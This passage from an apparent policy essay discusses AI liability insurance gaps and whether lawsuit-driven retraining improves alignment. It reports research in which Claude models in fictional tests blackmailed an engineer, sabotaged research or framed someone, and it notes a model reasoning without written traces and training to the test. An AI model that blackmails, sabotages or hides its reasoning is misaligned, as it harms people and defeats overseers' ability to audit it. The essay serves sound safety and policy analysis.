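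Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported that there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August 2026 and that no state-licensed insurer offered a replacement for the lost cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were also spreading through errors and omissions policies. These policies cover financial losses from professional mistakes, so they matter to a company whose AI product ruins a client's accounts.

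Most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warns that broad AI exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

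The largest developers also have gaps in their insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the company has given uncapped indemnities.

A small company without insurance may go bankrupt after an accident, as Vitek did, and leave the injured to sue its supplier. An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage also has no reason to inspect anyone's AI safety work.

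A few insurers inspect the AI systems they cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy rewards consistency more than safety, because an assistant that gave toxic doses at the same low rate in the initial assessment and a year later would not have got worse. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them.

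### Is a repair the same as alignment?

A developer that loses a case about suicide and retrains its model on similar conversations has fixed an important problem, but it has improved the model's alignment more generally only if the better behaviour carries over to situations nobody has sued about.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tested how far such training carries over, though not in response to a lawsuit. They put older Claude models in fictional scenarios that gave them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell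 to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

However, training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Another set of examples showed the assistant giving thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on these matched the best result on the original tests with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

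Anthropic saw the same difference in models it released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for some narrow faults, such as a particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The painkiller dose may be a narrow fault too, and a program that checks doses would help the next employee even if it taught the model nothing. Kutasov and colleagues worry more about training on a test for a broader problem, because the test then becomes less useful for detecting it. A developer could train on conversations like Adam Raine's and show a jury an excellent score on them, while the model still encouraged someone with an eating disorder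 to starve. The plaintiff's expert would need to test the model in situations the developer had not trained on.

Seeing the developer's new training examples would not settle the matter either. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A court may therefore learn less from a model's logs about why it acted as it did.

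The experiments come from one company and used mostly smaller or older models in invented situations. None tested a repair made in response to a lawsuit. Still, they give a reason to expect that liability will often lead to narrow repairs, because a plaintiff sues over a particular failure and the developer saves money by not repeating it. A developer that expected claims over many kinds of harm would have more reason to look for training that reduces them together. In these experiments, the broader training also needed less text.

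Courts and insurers could strengthen that reason by rewarding broader evidence. A court deciding on punitive damages could give a developer credit for good results in audits that its training had not targeted. An insurer could offer a discount for good results in similar audits and have outsiders write new scenarios for every renewal, so that the developer could not earn the discount by training on last year's scenarios.
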